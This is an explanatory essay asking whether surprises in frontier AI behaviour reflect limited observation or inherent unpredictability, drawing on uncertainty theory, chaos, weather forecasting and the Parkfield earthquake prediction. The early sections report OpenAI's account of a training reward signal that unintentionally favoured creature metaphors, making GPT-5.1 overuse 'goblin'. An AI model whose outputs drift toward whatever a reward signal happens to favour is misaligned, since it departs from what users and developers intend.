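# Whether failures to predict frontier AI behaviour reflect limited observation or inherent unpredictability

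## Limited observation or inherent unpredictability: what the question asks

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched the language model GPT-5.1, its chatbot ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the increase to a reward signal in training that unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them.

Frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) have surprised their makers in serious ways, and every such surprise has two possible explanations. One is *limited observation*, meaning that relevant information existed, but people did not measure it, did not understand it or did not use it. The other is *inherent unpredictability*, meaning that no feasible measurement beforehand would have been enough to predict the outcome. Both probably contribute to many failures.

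The answer affects what to do next. If the failures reflect limited observation, the remedy is better instruments, such as more tests before release or closer inspection of a model's internals. If they reflect inherent unpredictability, the remedy is safety margins, which means building and releasing systems so that unforeseeable outcomes do tolerable damage. Money spent on the wrong remedy is mostly wasted. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with farmers who need weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time. If the atmosphere allows that accuracy only up to 10 days ahead, investing in monthly forecasts does not help them.

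The question is whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour, and a good explanation after the event doesn't settle that. Xu and colleagues repeat a joke that economics has no theory that can predict a crisis but many that can explain one. OpenAI's account of the goblins is convincing, but the investigators already knew which word to look for when they started.

### Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty

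Statisticians and engineers use an older pair of terms for nearly the same distinction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing enough, and more data or a better model reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty (many papers write "aleatoric") comes from chance in the process itself, so learning more does not reduce it. A doctor waiting for a blood test has epistemic uncertainty about the patient, while a gambler watching a die roll has aleatory uncertainty about the number.

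A die obeys classical mechanics, although textbooks treat its roll as inherently random. Someone who knew the exact force of the throw, the spin, the air currents and the stiffness of the table could calculate the result, and the same goes for coin tosses, turbulent air and the thermal noise in a sensor. *Predictability*, a review of the physics of forecasting by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, attributes this idea to the French mathematician Laplace, who held that for anyone who knows the laws governing how a system evolves, its state at one time completely determines every later state. On this view, nearly all "randomness" is ignorance, and people call a variable "aleatory" once they have given up measuring it. Quantum mechanics is the one possible exception, and on some interpretations it isn't an exception either.

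The argument seems right about dice, but it is less useful than it looks. A process can follow fixed laws even if nobody can make the measurements needed to predict it. Some processes also magnify microscopic differences until they become visible, so any chance at the smallest scale can affect what we observe. The practical question about AI doesn't depend on whether the world is deterministic, because inherent unpredictability, as defined above, only requires that no *feasible* measurement would have helped. What is feasible depends on the instruments and budget available at the time, so a new instrument can make a claim of inherent unpredictability false.

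Specialists do not agree on what "epistemic" and "aleatory" mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collected the definitions that machine-learning researchers use and found that popular ones contradict each other. In their simplest example, a learner must answer yes or no and has narrowed its possible models to two, one on which "yes" is certain and one on which "no" is certain. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement among the remaining models, which is as large as it can be here. Others define it by how many models remain, which makes it close to zero because the learner has already ruled out all but two. Definitions of aleatory uncertainty also conflict. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve leaves some error even with infinite data. Some researchers call this error irreducible because no other straight line does better, while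 others call it reducible because a curve would remove it. Attempts to measure the two supposed kinds separately have not resolved the problem so far. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which, over a wide range of methods, estimates of the two measured almost the same thing, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

Whether uncertainty counts as reducible can even change during a conversation. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, considers a chatbot that lacks some of the information it needs to answer. Even a better model couldn't remove the uncertainty using only the text so far, but the uncertainty becomes reducible if the chatbot can ask a follow-up question. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, acknowledges that in ordinary data, too, measuring an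 additional feature can shrink uncertainty that people had counted as irreducible.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) define an uncertainty in engineering as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. The classification therefore depends on who is modelling and when. The two kinds also mix in practice. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind on a building. The gusts are random, but the engineer estimates their statistics from a finite record, so limited observation adds uncertainty about the randomness itself. A safety margin based on a short record may therefore be too small.

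For AI, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns the same dependence into a formula. The paper defines the unpredictability of an AI system, together with its users and tasks, as

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat p(V \mid H), v)\right]$$

Here *V* is the outcome to forecast, such as a correct or safe answer, *H* is the record so far, *v* is the outcome that occurs, and *S* is a penalty for the gap between forecast and result. The minimum runs over a family of predictors that fit within a budget *b*. Unpredictability is therefore the average penalty for the best predictor within that budget. A system can become more predictable without changing if someone finds a better predictor or has a larger budget.

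### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Chaos is the best understood case of a process that follows fixed laws and still defeats forecasters. Its defining property is sensitive dependence: tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. The growth is exponential, so an error that doubles in two days doubles again in the next two. Boffetta and colleagues give the time for which prediction is possible as roughly (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀), where δ₀ is the initial error, Δ the error the user can tolerate, and λ (the Lyapunov exponent) the rate at which errors grow. The doubling time equals ln 2 divided by λ, which allows a friendlier version:

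horizon = doubling time × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose a forecast's errors double every 2 days and the user can tolerate an error 32 times the initial one. Thirty-two is five doublings, so the forecast horizon is 10 days. Instruments that halve the initial error extend the horizon by one doubling time, or 2 days. Instruments that cut the initial error tenfold extend it by 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. Extending the horizon from 10 days to 30 would require cutting the initial error by a factor of about a thousand.

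In this formula, better measurement always extends the forecast, but each additional day is harder to gain than the last. For the atmosphere, however, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there is a finite limit that no improvement in instruments would extend. The natural choice for the tolerable error is the error of a guess from long-run averages, since nobody needs a forecast that is no better than that guess. The *forecast horizon* is therefore how far ahead a forecast stays better than such a guess.

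Sensitive dependence can occur without chance or hidden variables. In *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025) describe chaos as deterministic but not determinable. They work with the logistic map, which takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats. Although the rule is fully known, errors double at each step on average, so each additional decimal digit of precision adds only about 3.3 reliable steps. By their formula, a computer that carries 16 digits can compute about 43 steps for a user who needs 3 correct digits.

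They also found a way to remove the horizon for this particular rule. A change of variables turns the logistic map into a simpler one, which a computer can follow in exact fractions, so no rounding error builds up. This doesn't work for the weather, because nobody can know its starting state exactly. A similar method might work for software, whose starting state is a file and can be known exactly.

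Greater intelligence cannot make up for imprecise measurements of a chaotic system's starting state. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball. If the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, neither a human nor any conceivable AI can plan the next move. A better player has to win by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table. The statistics of the ball's motion may still be predictable.

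### Complex systems and the sources of failure

A complex system has many parts that affect one another, so nobody can work out the behaviour of the whole by adding up the behaviour of the parts. For example, tens of thousands of ants, each foraging and laying scent, together build a nest and divide the labour. Xu and colleagues place such systems between a mechanical clock, which is easy to predict, and a roll of dice. Small changes to a complex system sometimes have huge effects, and large ones sometimes have hardly any. Complex systems are not always chaotic, since a flock of birds moves in good order, and the one-line rule above shows that a simple system can be chaotic.

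Xu and colleagues say that complex systems have inherent unpredictability, since otherwise nobody would call them complex. This would settle the question for AI by definition, because a network with billions of interacting parts surely counts as complex. But how much unpredictability there is, and in which outcomes, is an empirical question, and most of their review is about ways to estimate it.

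A forecast can fail for at least four reasons. Chance may have decided the outcome. Sensitive dependence may have magnified a difference too small for the instruments to detect. The outcome may have depended on a variable that nobody knew about or, as is probably common, on a known variable that nobody checked.

It is hard to tell limited observation from inherent unpredictability using the record alone. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, A to F, all with the same expected performance of 62.5%. A simple function of how winding the road is predicts well where A will do badly. A simple function of fog works for B, while C and D need both variables. E and F show no evident pattern in either. A more complicated function of road and fog might fit them, or their failures might depend on something else, such as the age of the road markings, or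 be due to chance. A forecaster who records only bends and fog may never find out which.

### Language models as things to measure

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, puts their number at millions if not trillions.

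The weights start out random. A *training run* passes an enormous amount of text through the network, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A *random seed* is a single number that fixes the random choices in a computation, so runs with different seeds have different starting weights and take the text in a different order. Each complete run yields one model, which developers usually train further. *Fine-tuning* does this with a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, which introduced the goblins, the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

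The model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. The network takes in text, each layer computes intermediate numbers (the *activations*) from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get different answers, and a different word near the beginning can change the rest of the answer. The random draws also depend on a seed, and a developer can avoid them by always taking the most likely token.

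Meteorologists know in advance that pressure and temperature matter, but they have to measure them accurately and in enough places. Someone forecasting a network's behaviour has no such list of variables. Nguyen points out that older machine learning worked with explicitly defined attributes, and that electrons in physics have mass and spin, whereas a deep network learns its own features, in spaces with so many dimensions that they are hard to interpret. Nobody can specify beforehand what to measure, because these features form only during training and come without labels.

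Few scientists have had as much access to what they study as researchers who hold a model's weights. They can read every weight exactly and take *internal measurements*, which are quantities computed from weights or activations rather than outputs. They can also copy the model, change one thing, and run both copies a thousand times from an identical state, whereas meteorologists cannot return the atmosphere to an earlier state. Nguyen concludes that because mathematics and code specify a network completely, the limits of prediction come less from a mismatch between theory and reality than from how hard the systems are to understand. If that is right, limited observation, and especially people's failure to understand the systems, should be the default explanation for AI surprises.

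A complete specification of a model may not be enough to predict its behaviour. Some computations are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn the result is to carry them out, and by then the forecaster is observing the behaviour, not predicting it. If the forecast has to come before the training run, there are no weights to examine yet, and repeating the training of a frontier model just to see how much the results vary is extremely expensive. Once a model is released, its behaviour also depends on its users, whom forecasters can't replicate.

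By the definitions above, the goblin case is one of limited observation, though more of the usual tests would not obviously have revealed the problem. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of its responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Staff then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward signal for that personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. The comparison required no special tools, and in principle an engineer could have made it before anyone complained, but she would have needed a reason to pick "goblin" out of all the words in the language.

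### Repetition and the error floor

Two tests help to tell the explanations apart. The *repetition test* consists of running a process again from conditions that look identical and seeing how far the outcomes differ. If the outcomes agree, the recorded conditions contain whatever determines them and can be used to forecast. If the outcomes vary, this variation limits any forecast made from those conditions alone, but its cause could be chance, sensitive dependence, or an unrecorded variable that changed between runs. The definition only requires conditions that *look* identical because differences may have gone unrecorded.

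With software, the experimenter can choose which conditions to keep identical between runs. Boffetta and colleagues note that in systems with some randomness, one can compare two runs with the same random influences and slightly different starts, or two runs with different random influences. The two comparisons can give quite different results. For a language model, the experimenter can hold the seed fixed and change something else, or change the seed and hold everything else fixed. If variation between runs disappears when the seed is fixed, it came from the seed, which is a more precise answer than the life or earth sciences usually get.

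The other test is to add measurements and see whether the forecast error falls. If it does, at least the part that disappeared was due to limited observation. If it stops falling, the forecaster has reached an *error floor*, the error that remains however much data of a given kind anyone adds. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the floor with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If error is measured as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, a forecaster who knows nothing about the coin and says 50% has an average error of 0.25 per toss. One who has watched enough tosses to learn the bias has an average error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and watching more tosses will not reduce it.

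*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) has a proof that shows why the words "of a given kind" matter. Suppose there are two places to take samples and a hidden switch that is equally likely to be on or off. At the first place, every sample is a fair coin toss, independent of the switch. At the second, every sample shows the switch's position. A forecaster who must predict a result at the second place using data only from the first starts with one bit of uncertainty and still has one bit after a billion samples. A single sample from the second place removes all of it. The floor was real for data from the first place, but it was not evidence of inherent unpredictability.

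Young also covers the case between these extremes, in which a small share of the samples comes from the informative place. The error then does fall eventually, but *n* samples barely reduce it unless that share is at least about one in *n*. If one test in a million touches the circumstances that matter, ten thousand tests leave the error almost unchanged.

This theorem concerns a deliberately simple construction rather than frontier models, but it implies that the possible results of the second test are not equally informative. If adding a measurement reduces the error, that is direct evidence of limited observation, whereas an error that doesn't fall shows only that this kind of data can't reduce it further. The case for inherent unpredictability then depends on how many other kinds of data people have tried and on what happens in exact reruns.

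A common way to estimate what a network doesn't know is to train several copies independently and measure how much they disagree. Young proves that under certain kinds of training this disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. In the switch example, every copy would learn to answer "fifty-fifty", and their agreement would show that training is repeatable without revealing anything about the switch's position.

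### One output, a frequency, an ability, an unnamed behaviour

Whether a system is unpredictable depends on what is being forecast. A single output is often the hardest thing to forecast, because sampling deliberately adds chance. In the same system, the frequency of a kind of output may be easy to forecast. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, nobody can predict the next toss with confidence, but the number of heads in a thousand tosses will nearly always be within about 30 of 700. The share of answers that contain a given word or type of mistake behaves in much the same way, as long as the questions keep coming from the same mix and the word or mistake is common enough to count.

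Forecasting an ability is different again, especially for a model that does not exist yet. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that wants to know how well its next model will do on practical tasks, given only the computing power, the amount of text and the number of weights it plans to use. The forecaster has to extrapolate from other, usually smaller models. Such an extrapolation would miss an *emergent ability*, a skill that is absent in smaller models and seems to appear suddenly in larger ones.

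The formula for unpredictability requires an outcome, *V*, that someone has decided to score, so it can't be applied to behaviour that nobody has named. Before November 2025, nobody had listed "mentions of goblins" as an outcome to score. A forecaster can instead estimate something broader, such as the chance that users will find a new model odd in some way. In this case, a broader signal of that kind did work, though only after the fact. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check.

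## Weather forecasts: better instruments and a disputed limit

Weather forecasters compare their forecasts with the actual weather every day, so they have a long record of whether better measurement helped. One standard score uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5 km up. Forecasters subtract the long-run average height for each place and time of year from both the predicted and the actual heights, then correlate the two sets of differences. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast with no information scores about zero. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, call scores above 60% useful and those above 80% highly accurate.

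By this measure, forecasts for 3 to 10 days ahead have gained about one day of lead time per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather*, one-week forecasts are now about as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading global forecasting systems and upgraded it at the end of 2024. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the system's skill then improved more in 2025 than it had in any year for over a decade.

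### What bought the extra days

A global forecast starts from values for temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in every box of a three-dimensional grid, and most of the boxes contain no instrument. Data assimilation software fills the gaps. It takes an earlier short-range forecast as a first guess at the current weather, then adjusts it to fit observations from a window of several hours, giving less weight to the less reliable ones. The result, called the *analysis*, is the starting state for the next forecast. ECMWF adopted the modern version of this method in 1997, and by 2015 such systems took in about ten million observations a day.

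Satellites helped most where other observations were scarce. The Southern Hemisphere is mostly ocean, and in the 1980s its forecasts were much worse than the Northern Hemisphere's. They caught up after 1999, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to assimilation methods that could finally make good use of satellite data. Computing power also grew about tenfold every five years, which allowed smaller grid boxes and many runs of each forecast.

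The contributions of individual improvements are hard to separate because they depend on one another. A better model agrees more closely with the observations, which lets the assimilation software use more of them, which improves the next forecast. Researchers can isolate the effect of the instruments by freezing a forecasting system and rerunning it on the weather of successive years, so that only the observations change. The meteorologists Craig and Selz report such a comparison for 2002 to 2018 in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*. ECMWF's actual forecasts gained 1.1 days over that period, while the frozen system gained 0.3 days. New observations therefore account for only about a quarter of the improvement. The rest came from better models and better use of the data, which also count as reducing the limits on observation.

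Meteorologists can sometimes trace a bad forecast to a particular gap in the observations. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 that misplaced a large atmospheric wave. They followed the wave back to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were sparse. When they reran the forecast while keeping that region close to later analyses, the error over Europe fell by about half. The rerun used information that no forecaster had at the time, but ordinary wind measurements could have supplied at least some of it.

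### Lorenz in 1963 and in 1969

Edward Lorenz made two arguments about the limits of forecasting, and people often confuse them. In *Deterministic nonperiodic flow* (1963), he studied a highly simplified fluid, described by three equations, that shows sensitive dependence on initial conditions. But Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, points out that a forecaster using this model can still predict as far ahead as she likes if she makes the initial error small enough. Each halving of the error extends the forecast by the same amount of time, as in the horizon formula for simple chaos.

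The second argument is much more pessimistic. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, considered a fluid whose large and small movements affect each other. A storm system a thousand kilometres wide contains clouds, and the clouds contain turbulent eddies. Errors in the storm's position double in about three days, errors in a cloud double faster, and errors in an eddy faster still. Instruments precise enough to measure the clouds remove one source of error, but the remaining errors in the eddies grow more quickly, so each refinement extends the forecast by less than the last.

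A sum shows why this leads to a finite horizon. Suppose that forecasts reach 7 days and that the only thing limiting them is the size of the grid boxes. Halving the boxes adds a fraction *r* of 7 days, halving them again adds a fraction *r* of that gain, and so on. The total is

$$7 \times (1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots) = \frac{7}{1-r}\ \text{days}$$

Palmer uses *r* = ½ for simplicity, which gives 14 days. The standard theory of turbulence suggests a slightly larger value. In that theory, an eddy's speed is proportional to the cube root of its size, so its turnover time (size divided by speed) is proportional to size to the power 2/3. Halving the size multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If errors grow on the same timescale, *r* is 0.63 and the total is 1/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7, times the first term, which gives about 19 days. The first halving adds 4.4 days, the second 2.8 and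 the third about 1.8. After ten halvings, which would shrink a 10 km grid box to about 10 metres, all further refinements together would add less than three hours.

The 7 days are only an example, but the sum is finite whatever the first term is. On this account, any error, however small, limits the forecast to a fixed range. Lorenz estimated the range at about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. This would be inherent unpredictability in the sense defined earlier, since no feasible instrument has zero error. However, nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way. Palmer notes that the question is related to one of the Clay Institute's unsolved Millennium Prize problems.

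The argument also depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided among large and small movements. If energy falls off with the power *p* of the wavenumber (the inverse of size), the same reasoning gives *r* = 2^(−(3−*p*)/2). Turbulence theory has *p* = 5/3, which gives the 0.63 above. If *p* = 3, then *r* = 1, the sum has no limit, and better data always extends the forecast, as in 1963. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), cite observations that energy in the real atmosphere follows the steeper slope (*p* = 3) at large scales and the shallower one (*p* = 5/3) below roughly 400 km.

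Critics of the 1969 model focus on this point. Their main objection, given in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that Lorenz combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the shallow 5/3 slope. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) goes further and reports that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many scales can make the large-scale motion *more* predictable. The dispute is therefore about how strongly errors in clouds and eddies affect larger weather patterns, which cannot be determined from the sum.

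### Where the two weeks came from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the claim that weather is unpredictable beyond about two weeks to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. They found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere and extrapolated from there. Many people credit the claim to Lorenz, but the two-week figure did not come from his theory. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guarantees the eventual loss of predictability but "says nothing about the rate of decay".

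Estimates of this kind usually come from twin experiments. As Lorenz (1982) describes them, researchers run a model from two or more similar starting states, treat one run as the truth and another as the forecast, and measure how quickly the two separate. This is a form of repetition test, but it repeats the model rather than the weather. The closest substitute for the atmosphere itself would be to wait for the weather to return to nearly the same state, but Selz and Craig cite an estimate by Lorenz that this would take impractically long.

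The two-week limit was based on an estimate that forecast errors double every five days, a rate at which an error grows only about sevenfold in two weeks. In current models, errors of today's typical size double in about a day. The two-week figure is still used although the estimate behind it has been superseded, and *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* proposes calling it a hypothesis, by analogy with Moore's law.

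Later studies with much better models still found similar limits. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend skilful forecasts in the mid-latitudes to about 15 days. Twin experiments with models fine enough to simulate storm clouds give limits of about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

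Meteorologists distinguish *practical* predictability, how far ahead forecasts can reach with present instruments and models, from *intrinsic* predictability, how far they could reach with a perfect model and almost no initial error. Craig and Selz estimated both by running a physics-based model from 12 start dates and shrinking the initial errors step by step. They counted a forecast as useful until the energy of the error reached half its maximum. By that criterion, ECMWF's forecasts stay useful for about 7 days. A perfect model with today's initial errors would reach 8.5 days, and the intrinsic limit is about 13 days.

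Errors in the starting state cause the gap between 8.5 and 13 days, and better observations and assimilation could close it by reducing those errors to about 10% of their current size. Selz and colleagues estimated in 2022 that below this level the rapid growth of small-scale errors dominates, so further improving the starting state helps very little. In simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that uncertainty was greatest at the largest scales, and they suggested that these large-scale errors, rather than the growth of tiny ones, may often limit regional forecasts. If these estimates are right, limited observation explains most failed forecasts for day 10, but a failed forecast for day 20 would have failed with almost any instruments.

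### Starting conditions chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the second half of that conclusion. They used GraphCast, a forecasting neural network trained on reconstructions of the weather between 1979 and 2015. GraphCast takes in two states of the global atmosphere six hours apart and computes the state six hours later. Users can extend the forecast as far as they like by feeding the output back in.

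Because GraphCast is a neural network, the researchers could calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would change the forecast's error. They began with the standard analysis for a given date, ran a two-day forecast, and compared it with the weather that followed. They shifted every starting value slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeated this up to 100 times. Next they lengthened the forecast by three days and started again from the improved state. This resembles training a neural network, except that the input changes while the weights stay fixed.

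They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, with forecasts of up to 14 days. At ten days, the error averaged 86% less than in forecasts from the unmodified analyses. Across the start times, the reduction ranged from 77% to 91%. For 61 of the dates, they repeated the work at higher numerical precision and extended it to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for practical usefulness, a score of 60%, until day 27.5, and remained statistically distinguishable from the unmodified forecasts until day 33.

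These are hindcasts that nobody could have produced in 2020, because the method uses the later weather to find the starting state. Sensitive dependence also helps the search, since tiny changes to the starting state can greatly change the forecast by the second or third week. On a one-degree grid, the search can adjust roughly ten million starting values.

Even so, the result isn't trivial, because the weather sequence the researchers tried to match contains about 64 times as many numbers as the starting state, so they could not have just written the answer into the input. GraphCast must be able to follow the real large-scale weather closely for about a month. The changes to the starting state were also small, about the size of the errors in an ordinary analysis, and on average they made physical sense. They strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks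 in the subtropics. Independent balloon measurements suggest that the standard analyses underestimate part of this flow.

A forecaster could use that average correction in advance, but when Vonich and Hakim added it to the unmodified starting states, errors over 30 days fell by only 1–2%. Almost all of the benefit came from corrections specific to each date, which they could find only by looking at the weather that followed.

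Vonich and Hakim also tested whether the improved starting states were closer to the true atmosphere or merely suited to GraphCast. They ran all 732 of them through a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts improved most at four days, when errors were 21% lower on average, compared with 62% lower in GraphCast at the same range. Some individual forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather was at a disadvantage because it accepts only one of the two starting states and has no input for vertical wind. The researchers conclude that the corrections partly improve the analysis and partly compensate for GraphCast's own flaws, but they cannot yet determine how much each contributes. The Pangu-Weather results stop at 14 days, so they don't confirm anything about forecasts beyond the conventional limit.

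Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors scrambled large-scale weather within two weeks, no starting state should produce a forecast that tracks the real atmosphere for a month. This seems too strong, because the later weather contained the effects of clouds and eddies, and a search with access to that weather could have built some of those effects into the starting state. The experiment shows that good starting states exist for GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether any measurement could identify one in advance, which is the question that decides between limited observation and inherent unpredictability.

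### AI models without a butterfly effect

Another possibility is that GraphCast is more predictable than the atmosphere. Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, for the butterfly effect in Lorenz's 1969 sense, in which tiny errors grow rapidly in storm clouds, spread outwards and eventually alter the largest weather patterns. They ran each model five times from the weather on 26 June 2021, with starting conditions that differed by only a thousandth of their usual uncertainty. For comparison, they did the same with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of fluid motion.

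In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some, such as Pangu-Weather, showed no rapid growth. Others, including GraphCast, did, but the differences were spread evenly over the globe rather than following the rain. Selz and Craig attributed these differences to numerical noise, largely from the reduced precision of calculations on graphics processors. The rapid growth disappeared completely in two of the models when they ran on an ordinary processor.

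Selz and Craig then varied the initial differences from 100% of the usual uncertainty down to 0.1% and measured how long the forecasts stayed useful. In ICON, the benefit of smaller errors levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In Pangu-Weather and the models like it, every reduction kept forecasts useful for longer, with no sign of a limit, as in Lorenz's 1963 equations. In GraphCast, the benefit did level off, at about 15 days on a graphics processor and 17 on an ordinary processor, but only because of the noise. This fits the experience of Vonich and Hakim, who had to switch to higher precision to get useful corrections beyond 14 days.

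The probable cause is the training data. AI models learn from analyses, whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the differences in this test, so the models get no examples of what such tiny differences do. Selz and Craig add that training rewards a model for predicting the average of the plausible outcomes, so a well-trained model *should* give nearly the same forecast for two nearly identical states.

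The AI models still forecast well. ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own AI system in 2025 and reports that, for most variables, the AI system's errors are 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based system at ranges of up to 15 days. At today's level of initial error, the butterfly effect hardly matters. But the claim of predictability beyond 30 days depends on a model being right about what would happen if the initial errors nearly vanished, and an accurate forecast for next week is not evidence of that.

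All the runs in Selz and Craig's study start from a single date, although they cover the whole globe. More importantly, ICON is also a model, and its most detailed version needed too much computing power to include in the test that produced the 12 to 13 days. The result shows that AI and physics-based models differ on the limit, but it does not show directly that the atmosphere has the limit. Selz and Craig do have good reasons to trust the physics-based models more on this subject. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, in which case the lack of a butterfly effect in AI models would be a minor defect. They propose trying their optimised starting states in a conventional model. If those states still gave better forecasts than the ordinary analyses after three weeks in a model with realistic storm clouds, the case for a two-week limit would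 be considerably weaker.

Forecasters handle the remaining uncertainty by running an ensemble, typically about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and treating the spread of the results as a measure of how predictable the weather is that day. Palmer describes relief agencies that set a threshold probability for extreme weather in advance and send food, medicine and shelter once the forecast probability exceeds it. An ensemble can also remain useful for longer than any single forecast, up to about 23 days in one ECMWF study, because averaging removes some of the random error.

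## Earthquakes, life outcomes and hit songs: where more data helped little

Seismologists who try to predict the next large earthquake on a particular fault may wait decades to check their prediction, whereas weather forecasters can check theirs daily. At Parkfield, a town in central California, seismologists thought they knew roughly when the next earthquake would come, and they installed their instruments in advance.

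### The Parkfield forecast

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the Parkfield section of the San Andreas fault in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average just under 22 years apart. The earthquakes were also similar. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, noted that those of 1934 and 1966 started at the same point and broke the fault in the same direction, each 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock.

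The regularity had a plausible physical explanation. Northwest of Parkfield the two sides of the fault creep past each other steadily, while to the southeast they stay locked until a very large earthquake. The Parkfield section is a stuck patch in between, and the moving rock around it adds stress at a nearly constant rate. Bakun and Lindh supposed that the patch breaks when the stress reaches a fixed threshold, unless a smaller shock nearby sets it off sooner, so an earthquake could come early but not late. They treated the 1934 earthquake, which came a decade ahead of schedule, as one of these early failures and left it out when they fitted a line to the dates. Extending the line gave a date of January 1988 for the next earthquake, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 years either way, so they expected it before 1993.

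They also hoped to detect a warning. Observers had seen fresh cracks in the ground 12 days before the 1966 earthquake, and an irrigation pipeline that crosses the fault had broken about nine hours before it. If slow slip on the fault caused either of these, good instruments should detect such slip next time. The US Geological Survey and its partners set up lasers that could measure a change of about 1 mm over lines 5 to 8 km long, strainmeters in boreholes that could detect the rock stretching or shrinking by one part in a billion, and wires across the fault to record creep.

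The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the forecast window closed. CISN's *Comparison with the forecast*, an assessment by California's seismic network, found that the forecast was right about the place and size but wrong about the time. The rupture began at the southeast end and ran northwest, the opposite direction to the earlier ruptures, and no foreshock preceded it.

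Part of the timing error was limited observation in the sense that people misread information they had, not that they lacked instruments. The five known intervals were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a standard deviation of about 7 years. If they are treated as draws from a normal distribution, with 1934 included, a 95% range for the next interval runs from about zero to 44 years, or any time from 1966 to 2010. The actual wait of 38 years falls inside that range. CISN attributes the narrow window to the hypothesis about 1934 and says that by current models the 2004 earthquake was not late. But correcting the mistake would only have widened the window to reflect the real uncertainty, and a 44-year window is not much use to anyone deciding when to prepare.

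Even the correct prediction of place and size may deserve less credit than it gets. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* argues that the prediction was vague in several important respects and that an earthquake fitting its general description was reasonably likely to occur by chance.

### What the instruments recorded

The 2004 Parkfield earthquake was the best recorded in the world up to that time, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006). Sensors in the area were monitoring water levels in wells, strain, electric and magnetic fields, and seismic waves, but none seems to have recorded anything statistically unusual beforehand.

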